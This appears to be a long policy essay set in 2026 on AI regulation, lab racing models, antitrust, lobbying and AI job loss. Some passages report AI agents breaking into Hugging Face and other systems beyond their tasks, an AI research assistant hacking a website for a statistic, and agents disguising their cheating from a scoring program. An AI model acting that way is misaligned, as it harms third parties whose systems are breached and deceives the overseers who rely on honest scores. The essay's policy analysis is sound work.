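Local politicians were more active. At a New York City Council hearing on 5 October, former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described a reckless culture at the companies. The council's speaker publicly asked the companies' representatives how likely a catastrophe was. OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said she didn't know, and that a 1% chance would be as unacceptable as 20%. The council is considering rules on disclosure, outside approval and rewards for whistleblowers, though a city can't do much about a model trained in another state.

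By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the newsletter Transformer that month, explains that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in other respects:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
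- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before they release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

The third proposal, liability, fits the 2026 incidents best. A rule about releases would not have protected Hugging Face, because the model mainly responsible was never meant for the public. Liability would give developers a reason to secure their tests even when nobody is checking, because they would have to pay for damage that victims now pay for themselves.

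The EU already had a law, the AI Act, which since August has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps that month.

The law may not cover these incidents. The Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers think this exemption applies to these incidents. The exemption excludes testing "in real world conditions", but it's unclear whether a test that escapes by accident counts as such testing.

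### Whether the alarm is overstated

Several facts make these incidents less alarming. The known harm was modest. Most of the models had been told to hack something, and they ran without the safeguards that customers' versions have. OpenAI later found that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when it tested them with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. Anthropic found no sign that Claude had goals beyond its task or had tried to hide what it did. OpenAI's agents tried to disguise their cheating from the scoring program, but Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive humans.

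These points apply less to the Medicare breach and the hospital data. An AI research assistant that breaks into a website when it can't get a statistic is a problem for ordinary users too, even if the statistic is routine.

Critics also suspect that the alarm helps the companies, since a story about a dangerously clever model helps advertise it. An expert quoted by Scimex, a science news service, said the real story was "economics, geopolitics and governance" and noted that OpenAI was preparing for a possible trillion-dollar stock market listing. Companies that call for regulation may also hope to write it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, discusses a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would have overridden much state law. He takes the dangers of AI very seriously, but he did not think the draft was clearly better than passing no bill.

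The companies' motives are a reason to read their proposals carefully, but the evidence for the incidents doesn't come only from them. Hugging Face detected the intruder itself, and the Australian government confirmed the flaw in its portal. Any publicity OpenAI gained from the disclosures also came with a subpoena and an Australian inquiry into whether it could face criminal charges.

### Whether four months is slow

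On the more hopeful reading, governments have moved quickly, and three serious proposals in Congress are a respectable start. Only four and a half months passed between OpenAI's disclosure in July and early December. The Oil Pollution Act took 17 months, even though Congress had been working on the subject for years, and the first federal law against sexual deepfakes took more than seven years.

On a less hopeful reading, the incidents have changed what people say more than what companies must do. No government has yet imposed a new safety duty on a frontier developer because of them. The EU's powers came from a law it passed two years earlier, and the first US federal response was a set of promises. The leading developers called for a slowdown, but their calls weren't binding on anyone.

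So far, the record fits the second reading better for governments, though companies did change how they run tests. It also fits Kingdon's theory reasonably well. The EU had a law ready and is preparing to use it. The United States now has proposals, but its president doesn't accept that there is much of a problem. A weakness of the theory is that one can blame almost any failure afterwards on a lack of political will, so its prediction should be stated now. If Kingdon is right, no federal law will follow unless the White House changes its mind or another incident does much more damage. A law that took as long as the Oil Pollution Act would pass by the end of 2027.

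## Competition between AI developers who call their own work dangerous

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day. Their companies have kept competing to build the most capable AI.

All four have warned about the danger for years, so misperception is a poor explanation of the race. A collective action problem is a better one, since all would gain from restraint but any company that held back alone would lose. That explanation is also convenient for the companies, because it makes the race look like nobody's fault, so it is worth checking against what they do when they have a choice.

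### From the 2023 statements to a call to slow down

In March 2023, Musk and thousands of others signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training the most powerful models for six months. No leading laboratory announced a pause, and Musk launched xAI that July. In May 2023, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

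In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. He argues that the models of the time could barely act as agents or deceive anyone, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair defence of waiting on research, but a weaker one of waiting on laws and inspections, which take years to set up and which governments could have started on in 2023.

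The warnings became more frequent in 2026. In January, Amodei published a 20,000-word essay on the dangers (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*). In June, days after filing confidentially to go public, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from a slowdown if its global peers agreed and someone could enforce it (Bloomberg, 2026, *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters*). In late July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI if that became necessary. Fortune (2026) listed Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist among them.

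Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry a few days before Amodei's September essay. He accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", according to AFP's *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*.

Amodei said he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet. Under his three-step plan, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it, companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would try to reach a deal with authoritarian states. He doesn't want to halt training, but he thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if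 laboratories used it well.

The first step has partly happened, since Anthropic and OpenAI have both let evaluators in, but the second hasn't. On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for each company to have internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the accord sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

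Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that OpenAI launched a range of more independent AI products on the same day as Trump's "constitution". In a prospectus leaked that day, Anthropic set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Altman said OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could make confident safety decisions, but the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

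### A race between two laboratories

A simplified example shows how a laboratory could believe its own warnings and still race. Two laboratories compete for a prize worth 1, and each can be careful or cut corners. If there is a disaster, nobody gets the prize and each laboratory also loses an amount D. The chance of disaster is 5% if both are careful, 10% if one cuts corners and 20% if both do. A laboratory that cuts corners alone wins 70% of the time. If both make the same choice, each is equally likely to win.

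A laboratory's expected payoff is the chance of no disaster times its chance of winning, minus the chance of disaster times D, where D is the loss from a disaster relative to the value of winning. Suppose D = 1 and only one laboratory cuts corners. With a 10% chance of disaster and a 70% chance of winning, its expected payoff is 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.53.

| This laboratory | Its rival | Chance of disaster | Payoff if D = 1 | Payoff if D = 4 |
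|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 5% | 0.425 | 0.275 |
| Cuts corners | Careful | 10% | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Careful | Cuts corners | 10% | 0.17 | −0.13 |
| Cuts corners | Cuts corners | 20% | 0.20 | −0.40 |

With D = 1, cutting corners gives a laboratory a higher payoff whether its rival is careful (0.53 against 0.425) or cuts corners too (0.20 against 0.17). This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both cut corners and each gets 0.20, less than half the 0.425 each would have got if both had been careful. Neither laboratory has misjudged anything, and telling them more about the danger wouldn't help.

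When D = 4, being careful is the better choice whatever the rival does, so the dilemma disappears. When D is between about 1.3 and 3.1, each laboratory does best by doing the opposite of its rival, so one cuts corners and the other stays careful.

D includes only what the laboratory itself stands to lose, such as its business and its reputation. Suppose the rest of the world also loses 100 times the value of the prize in a disaster. When both laboratories cut corners instead of being careful, the chance of disaster rises by 15 percentage points, which adds 15 times the value of the prize to outsiders' expected loss. This loss is an externality, so it doesn't change any payoff in the table, and a laboratory that cares only about its own payoff will ignore it however large it is.

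Extinction is a partial exception, because it would kill the laboratories' leaders too. The externality is probably worse for a smaller disaster, such as a cyberattack that ruins thousands of other businesses but not the developer. Liability would raise D by making developers pay, but a company can't pay more than it owns. One expert in Saeri and colleagues' survey suggested that developers form a mutual insurance company and use it to police one another.

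A deal between the laboratories would solve only part of the problem, because they would choose the level of risk that suits them jointly, which could still be far too high for everyone else.

### More teams, more rivalry, more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented a more general model two years before OpenAI existed. Each of *n* teams has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

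If nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, a team that lowers its safety *s* by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to the team, so its expected gain is about ε*se*/μ. Its expected loss is ε/*n*, because the extra danger matters only if the team wins, which happens one time in *n*. Teams stop lowering safety when the gain and loss are equal, at *s* = μ/(*en*), or stay at full safety if that figure is above 1.

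The model has similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know every team's. With μ = 1, the chance of disaster is as follows.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

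More enmity between teams always raises the risk, and adding teams usually does. The risk falls as μ rises, because skill then counts for more than recklessness. Surprisingly, information about capabilities also raises the risk, because a team that knows it is weak has reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has reason to cut its safety margin.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that each team chooses once and can't react to the others, and that no team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

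### Models in which rivals hold back

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) drop the first assumption. In their model, two firms watch each other and can change speed at any time. A disaster would end both firms' profits, and it becomes more likely the further the leading firm gets ahead of safety research. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, endless racing can't be an equilibrium, and a firm in the lead will stop and wait for safety research or its rival to catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or restraint can be an equilibrium, and which one occurs depends largely on what each firm expects the other to do.

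In the newer model, secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm can build a hidden lead before its rival responds. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model could not respond to one another, which is largely why information hurt them. Real laboratories do respond to one another, so the newer result seems the better guide, and it supports Amodei's decision to start with outside evaluators. Profit alone can also produce restraint in the newer model, so a race between companies isn't inevitable.

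Gan tries to quantify the race with a model of three laboratories during the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the laboratories race, this period lasts 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, it lasts 69 months and the chance falls to 6%. If just one laboratory slows to that pace, the others slow somewhat too, but the chance falls only to 57%. One laboratory's restraint achieves about 27% of what the common rule does.

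The 75% is an assumption taken from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not a result of the model. When Gan assumes 25% instead, the common rule brings the risk down to 3.8%. The ideal rule is also extreme, since it leaves only 0.06% of computing power for making models more capable. A rule that allowed at most 12 months of delay, closer to what Amodei has in mind, would still leave a 47% chance of catastrophe in the main case. Like the two-laboratory example, the model leaves out losses to everyone else, so even the common rule is best for the laboratories rather than for the public.

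Models like these assume that companies calculate their best move, but people in a race may simply hate falling behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe work was faster and earned more immediately, but it built up a private risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the version described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), unsafe work moves a company 1.5 steps per round instead of 1, and a company that is unlucky at the end loses everything it has earned.

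The researchers predicted that the level of risk would affect people's choices, but the data didn't support this. Participants' early choices, their opponents' behaviour and the fear of falling behind explained unsafe development better. We can't learn much about a company with a board and lawyers from a game played for small stakes, but the result suggests that raising D may work less well on people than it does in theory.

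### Promises that depend on rivals

The companies' safety policies are better evidence of competitive pressure. In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing training if its safety measures couldn't keep up with its models. In February 2026, it replaced this with a weaker promise to delay development if it was ahead of its competitors and also thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were pushing ahead.

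OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, allowing itself to relax its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any relaxation and to stay more protective than that developer.

A conditional promise can be sensible. In the two-laboratory example, offering "I'll be careful if you are" is better than being careful alone and losing. But the least careful company may set the standard for all the others, especially if each company decides for itself whether a rival has broken the condition.

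Developers have also sometimes shown restraint. By its own account, Anthropic held back its first chatbot in 2022, partly to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and the race began anyway, much as Gan's model would predict. More recently, OpenAI says it paused the training and testing of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and that this hurt its competitive position (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). The pause means more than signing a statement, but it came after OpenAI's agents had broken into other people's systems.

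### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

US law may forbid laboratories to slow down together even if all of them want to. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a deal among competitors to produce less is normally a clear violation. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 proposal for developers to stop work when tests find dangerous abilities, named antitrust law as an obstacle. Felstead (2026) raised the problem again in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* after Anthropic suggested in June that developers pause jointly.

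On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their argument that the leaders' statements amounted to a deal that makes subscriptions less valuable. They object to a private agreement that would "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

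The plaintiffs will first have to prove that there was an agreement. Musk's post that "Dario is right" expresses a shared opinion but doesn't commit him to training models more slowly.

If there was a deal, however, safety may be a weak defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding. The association had argued that competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was the problem. Courts are more tolerant of shared technical standards and generally weigh their benefits against their harm. An agreement on how to test models is therefore much safer legally than an agreement on how fast to build them, but Gan's common rule limits speed.

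Amodei had foreseen this and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that the companies didn't need to wait for one. Republican Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce also opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators.

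Another route is an industry regulator under government supervision. Amodei has endorsed one modelled on FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers, according to Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026).

Antitrust law is an obstacle to a joint slowdown, but it has never stopped a company from slowing down on its own or from supporting a law that would bind every developer.

### A limit on how capable AI may become

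In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, then called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. The proposal doesn't settle where the first limit would be or what a company would have to show.

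Any such limit requires a way to measure capability. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower number is better. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10, as though it were guessing among ten equally likely words. Perplexity takes little computation to calculate and doesn't depend on anyone's choice of test questions.

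Kaplan replied on 4 December in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that it would push laboratories to use more reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for completing tasks.

That last objection is serious because reinforcement learning can make a model a much better agent without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay under the limit while its agents became far more capable. Reinforcement learning is also the kind of training in which models learn to cheat for a higher score. Perplexity could still be useful as one of several measures, and OpenAI proposes using it alongside other tests. At least the two companies are now arguing about how to measure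 a limit, which is more concrete than anything they said in 2023.

### Lobbying and election money

A law that bound every developer would end the prisoner's dilemma and avoid the antitrust problem. Companies' actions on legislation are therefore a good test of how sincere their warnings are.

AI developers have a mixed record of supporting regulation. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required the largest developers to take precautions against catastrophe. Musk supported it and OpenAI opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it. In June 2026, Amodei went further and said the government should be able to block dangerous AI (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). That month, OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework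 in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders (Khan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026).

Spending on lobbying has grown quickly. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on lobbying the federal government in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million, and Meta, which has many other interests in Washington, spent about $26 million. These totals don't show what each company lobbied for, and Anthropic has lobbied for some rules that other companies opposed.

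The election spending is much larger and easier to interpret. Leading the Future, a group that wants a single, light set of national rules, said it had raised $125 million in 2025, mostly from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and from Brockman and his wife. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state law on AI safety and was running for Congress. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. By then, Meta had committed about $65 million to its own groups working on state elections.

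Brockman has called for limits on superintelligence while helping to pay for a campaign against a politician who tried to regulate AI. These positions can be consistent, since someone may want strict federal rules and no state ones. But the campaign immediately showed lawmakers that they could lose an election for writing an AI safety law, while the limits are still a proposal. This fits the political causes Bazerman and Watkins describe, except that here the other side also has a well-funded group.

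### The fight over state laws

Most binding AI rules in the United States come from the states, so the industry has tried to get Congress to override them. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it that July. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't cancel state laws, but the threat of a federal lawsuit may discourage states from passing new ones.

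There is a reasonable argument for letting federal law pre-empt state AI laws. A developer can't easily train a different model for each state, and 50 sets of rules would be hardest on small companies, which can't afford the lawyers. But if Congress overrides the state laws before it passes federal rules, developers may face no binding rules in the meantime, and they would have less reason to help pass any. So far the states have kept their powers, and none of the three main proposals now before Congress would override stronger state laws.

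### The case for competition

Some critics think the warnings are a competitive tactic. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that Amodei's fears conveniently hurt his competitors. Strict rules can favour large companies, which can afford to comply. The warnings have hardly damaged Anthropic's business either, since its revenue grew 14-fold in the second quarter of 2026, according to Semafor. But a competitive motive doesn't explain why Anthropic would also tell investors, whose money it needs, that its product might be catastrophic. Most likely the fear is sincere and the company also knows that it benefits from some of the remedies.

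Another objection is that competition makes AI safer. Customers don't want a chatbot that leaks their files, and they can switch to a rival. In its November proposal, OpenAI credits competition with driving progress and preventing a concentration of power. Anthropic's founders hoped for what Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) offers some support for this. In its model, one company supplies a language model to several others that build products on it. Competition generally leads those product companies to invest more in safety than would be best for the industry's profits. The supplier may invest too little, because it doesn't receive the full benefit of its own safety work. Competition therefore seems to help most with failures that customers notice and can punish, and much less with harm to outsiders,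 such as a break-in at a company that never bought the product.

Slowing down also has downsides, and they could be enormous. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent even 5% of those deaths, a year's delay would result in 3 million more deaths.

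The same arithmetic can support delay. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so a year's delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.04 percentage points. Someone who takes the laboratories' own estimates of the danger seriously should readily accept that delay. But it could easily do more harm than good if it only lowered the chance of a lesser disaster, such as one that costs hundreds of billions of dollars but kills few people.

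All of this assumes that a delay would reduce the risk. It might not if the laboratories wasted the time, or if less careful developers in China or elsewhere used it to catch up. Amodei admits that the global step of his plan may be much harder than the others, and Gan's model doesn't include foreign rivals. The American companies may have enough of a lead to slow down somewhat without losing it, but a larger slowdown would depend more on countries that haven't agreed to one.

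## Job loss from AI: widely expected, uncertain in size, and little prepared for

Politicians who try to regulate AI companies may face a well-funded campaign against them. Preparing for job losses from AI probably wouldn't win them many votes either, because most voters expect the losses but few choose a candidate based on the issue.

Job loss is also the hardest of these risks to call neglected, because economists disagree about how much has happened and nobody has shown which remedy would work. This makes the case for waiting to act stronger than it was for sexual deepfakes or biased police software.

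### Worry that doesn't decide votes

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 79% of American adults expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs within ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 62% to 75%. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) describes a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters in May, in which 40% called it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation and another 37% called it very urgent.

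AI was much less important as a voting issue. Blue Rose Research (2026), a Democratic polling firm, ranked it 29th of 39 issues, although its importance had risen more than any other issue's over the previous year. By contrast, 84% of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote, according to Hartig (2026), in *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*.

Timing probably explains part of the gap. People expect AI to cut jobs over ten years, but most don't think the country is short of jobs today. *Americans See Health Care Costs, Deficit, Inflation as Big Problems* (Gracia and Shepard, 2026) found in April that 36% of adults considered unemployment a very big problem. That tied for the lowest figure among the 13 problems in the survey, though it had risen 11 points since early 2025. Some people may also expect AI to take mainly other people's jobs.

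Voters who care about AI may not know which party to vote for. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) found in July that 49% of adults were very concerned about AI's role in the economy, but 51% agreed with neither party on AI policy.

### The November 2026 elections

In the midterm elections of 3 November, voters had few ways to express a view on AI and jobs, but many chances to vote on data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI. Opponents won 40 of 41 local ballot measures according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026), and 46 of 47 according to the pollster Alex Lundry's *Data Center Doldrums* (2026). In both counts, their only loss was in Harwood, a small town in North Dakota.

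It is less clear whether AI affected the choice of candidates, because the polls seem to contradict each other. The table combines figures from Mills, Lundry and Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026).

| Survey | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC, October | Most important issue facing the country | 3% chose AI data centres |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove people's vote | 1% chose AI, the lowest of any option |
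| AP Voter Poll | Whether AI data centres were "crucial" to the vote | About 25% said yes |
| NBC exit poll | Whether AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor | 56% said yes |

Most of the difference comes from how the questions were asked. People who have to pick one issue will usually pick the one that matters most to them, but people who can rate each issue separately may call most of them major. In NBC's exit poll, 90% called government corruption a major issue, and 89% said the same of the cost of living.

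Poll results also depend on how questions are worded. Lundry describes an experiment by the polling firm TrueDot, in a survey that OpenAI paid for. TrueDot asked a random half of its sample how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. In that half, 33% said "a lot" or "some". The lower figure is probably more accurate, because asking people how much an issue influenced them encourages them to say it had some influence.

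Opposing data centres didn't clearly win elections either. Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had taken a hard line on them, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). But Reason notes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. It attributes this to Republicans having turned against data centres too, so the issue no longer set the candidates apart.

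Opposition to data centres is not a mandate to prepare for job losses. In TrueDot's survey, the most common worry about data centres was higher electricity bills, at 23%, while 15% named harms from AI. Blocking a data centre may keep a town's power bills down, but it does not stop a local bookkeeper from losing her job to AI that her employer runs on rented computers in another state.

Lundry also found that the side that wanted restrictions averaged 81% in advisory votes on whether people wanted data centres in their area, but only 51% in five votes on general planning rules. The towns differed in other ways, so this only suggests that voters are much keener to object to a specific building than to support a change in procedure. That would make it harder to win votes with a better system of unemployment insurance.

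### Why relief wins votes and preparation doesn't

Research on natural disasters has found a similar pattern in how people vote. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) combined presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 with records of damage from storms, floods and other disasters in American counties. It also used figures for federal spending on relief after disasters, such as payments to farmers who had lost their crops, and on preparedness before them, such as flood defences.

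The study compared each county with itself over time, so a county that always votes Republican couldn't distort the result, and it also adjusted for nationwide swings. Doubling the relief a county received raised the vote share of the president's party there by about half a percentage point. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote.

Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on disaster preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in total. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, or about $16 on relief for every dollar on preparedness.

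They suggest several reasons, though they didn't test them against one another. A relief cheque goes to a particular person, who knows where it came from. A flood defence protects everybody a little, and it may not be needed until another president is in office. Even then, nobody sees the damage it prevented.

The same reasons apply to job loss. A government that sends money to laid-off workers can expect some thanks. But if it prepares so well that people move smoothly into new work, voters may conclude the danger was exaggerated. Even a politician who judges the risk correctly could therefore gain more support by waiting for the layoffs before acting.

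A dollar spent preparing for AI may not save $15, because engineers know how to build a flood defence but retraining has a mixed record. A large federal evaluation of American job training in the 2010s found that funding it raised earnings little or not at all. But the economist Benjamin Hyman found that a programme for workers who had lost their jobs to foreign trade raised the earnings of those it helped by about $50,000 over ten years. The study's voting result is also open to doubt, because presidents may send relief where they expect it to win votes.

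### What the labour market shows so far

The best-known evidence that AI is already reducing employment concerns young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University analysed the payroll records of millions of Americans. An occupation is "exposed" to AI if AI can do many of its tasks. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% after late 2022 relative to the least exposed ones, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

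The 13% figure accounts for anything that affected a whole company equally, such as falling sales, but not for every other possible cause. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and many technology companies were cutting back after hiring too many people during the pandemic. The pattern also appeared when the researchers left out technology companies, which makes AI a more plausible cause but doesn't prove it.

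Other studies found much smaller effects. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records. They found no effect of chatbots on pay or hours, and ruled out average effects larger than about 1%. Yale University's Budget Lab reported in October 2025 that the mix of American jobs was changing only slightly faster than it had when the internet arrived.

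These results can all be true. If companies stop hiring beginners but keep existing employees at the same hours and pay, the total number of jobs barely changes at first. The Danish study also covers workers who used the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, so it provides little evidence about agents that complete whole tasks.

Call centres are a more direct test, because chatbots are built to answer routine questions. But a fall in call-centre employment wouldn't prove that AI was the cause, because companies have been moving customers to websites and apps for years, which also reduces calls.

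The Philippines is one of the largest providers of call centre work, and its industry kept adding workers after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Chatbots may still have eliminated jobs there, since the industry might have grown faster without them, and its headcount includes other office work such as accounting. Companies may also be moving calls from richer countries to Filipinos who use AI, in which case AI would be adding jobs in the Philippines while eliminating them in those countries.

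The broadest figure, labour's share of income, is the hardest to interpret. Employees' pay and benefits make up roughly half of America's gross domestic income, but that share had been falling slowly for decades before ChatGPT was released. Gross income also includes the cost of replacing worn-out equipment, so a boom in spending on computer chips that last only a few years can lower labour's share without anyone losing a job.

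These studies suggest that AI has probably reduced hiring for some entry-level jobs, but they don't show large losses across the economy.

### Forecasts that missed

People who favour waiting can point to earlier alarms. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk (a probability of at least 70%) of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They and other researchers judged by hand whether computers could do the work in each of 70 occupations. Frey and Osborne then used a statistical model to extend those judgements to 702 occupations, based on the skills each requires.

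The figure described what might become technically possible, and Frey and Osborne said they were not predicting how many jobs would disappear. Many news reports dropped that distinction. Over the next decade, American employers added about 20 million jobs. A 2016 study for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimated that only 9% of jobs were at high risk. It examined what individual workers do and found that most jobs thought to be at high risk include tasks that are hard to automate.

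Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind modern AI, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He thought it was obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten. In 2025, The New York Times reported that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the paper that he had been talking only about reading images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

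If people had followed his advice, hospitals would now be short of radiologists, who take more than a decade to train. Throughout the 2010s, governments and charities urged people to learn to code as protection against automation. That may have been a similar mistake, since young software developers are now among the workers whose employment fell most in the Stanford study.

These failures are good reasons to distrust forecasts that name a date or an occupation. They are weaker evidence against large job losses, because the AI of 2016 could label a picture but couldn't do a day's work on a computer.

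### What waiting is worth

One can calculate the value of waiting. Suppose a government could set up a retraining and income insurance programme for $30 billion, and there is a 50% chance that AI will cause large job losses. Those losses would do $100 billion of harm without the programme and $20 billion with it. The government could act now or wait until it knows whether the losses are coming.

| Choice | Cost if no large losses | Cost if large losses | Average cost |
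|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | $0 | $100 billion | $50 billion |
| Act now | $30 billion | $50 billion | $40 billion |
| Wait, and losses come slowly | $0 | $50 billion | $25 billion |
| Wait, and losses come fast | $0 | $90 billion | $45 billion |

If losses come slowly, waiting is clearly better, because there is a 50% chance that the government won't need the programme and won't have to pay for it. If the delay adds $40 billion of harm that a late programme can't undo, as in the last row, acting now is better.

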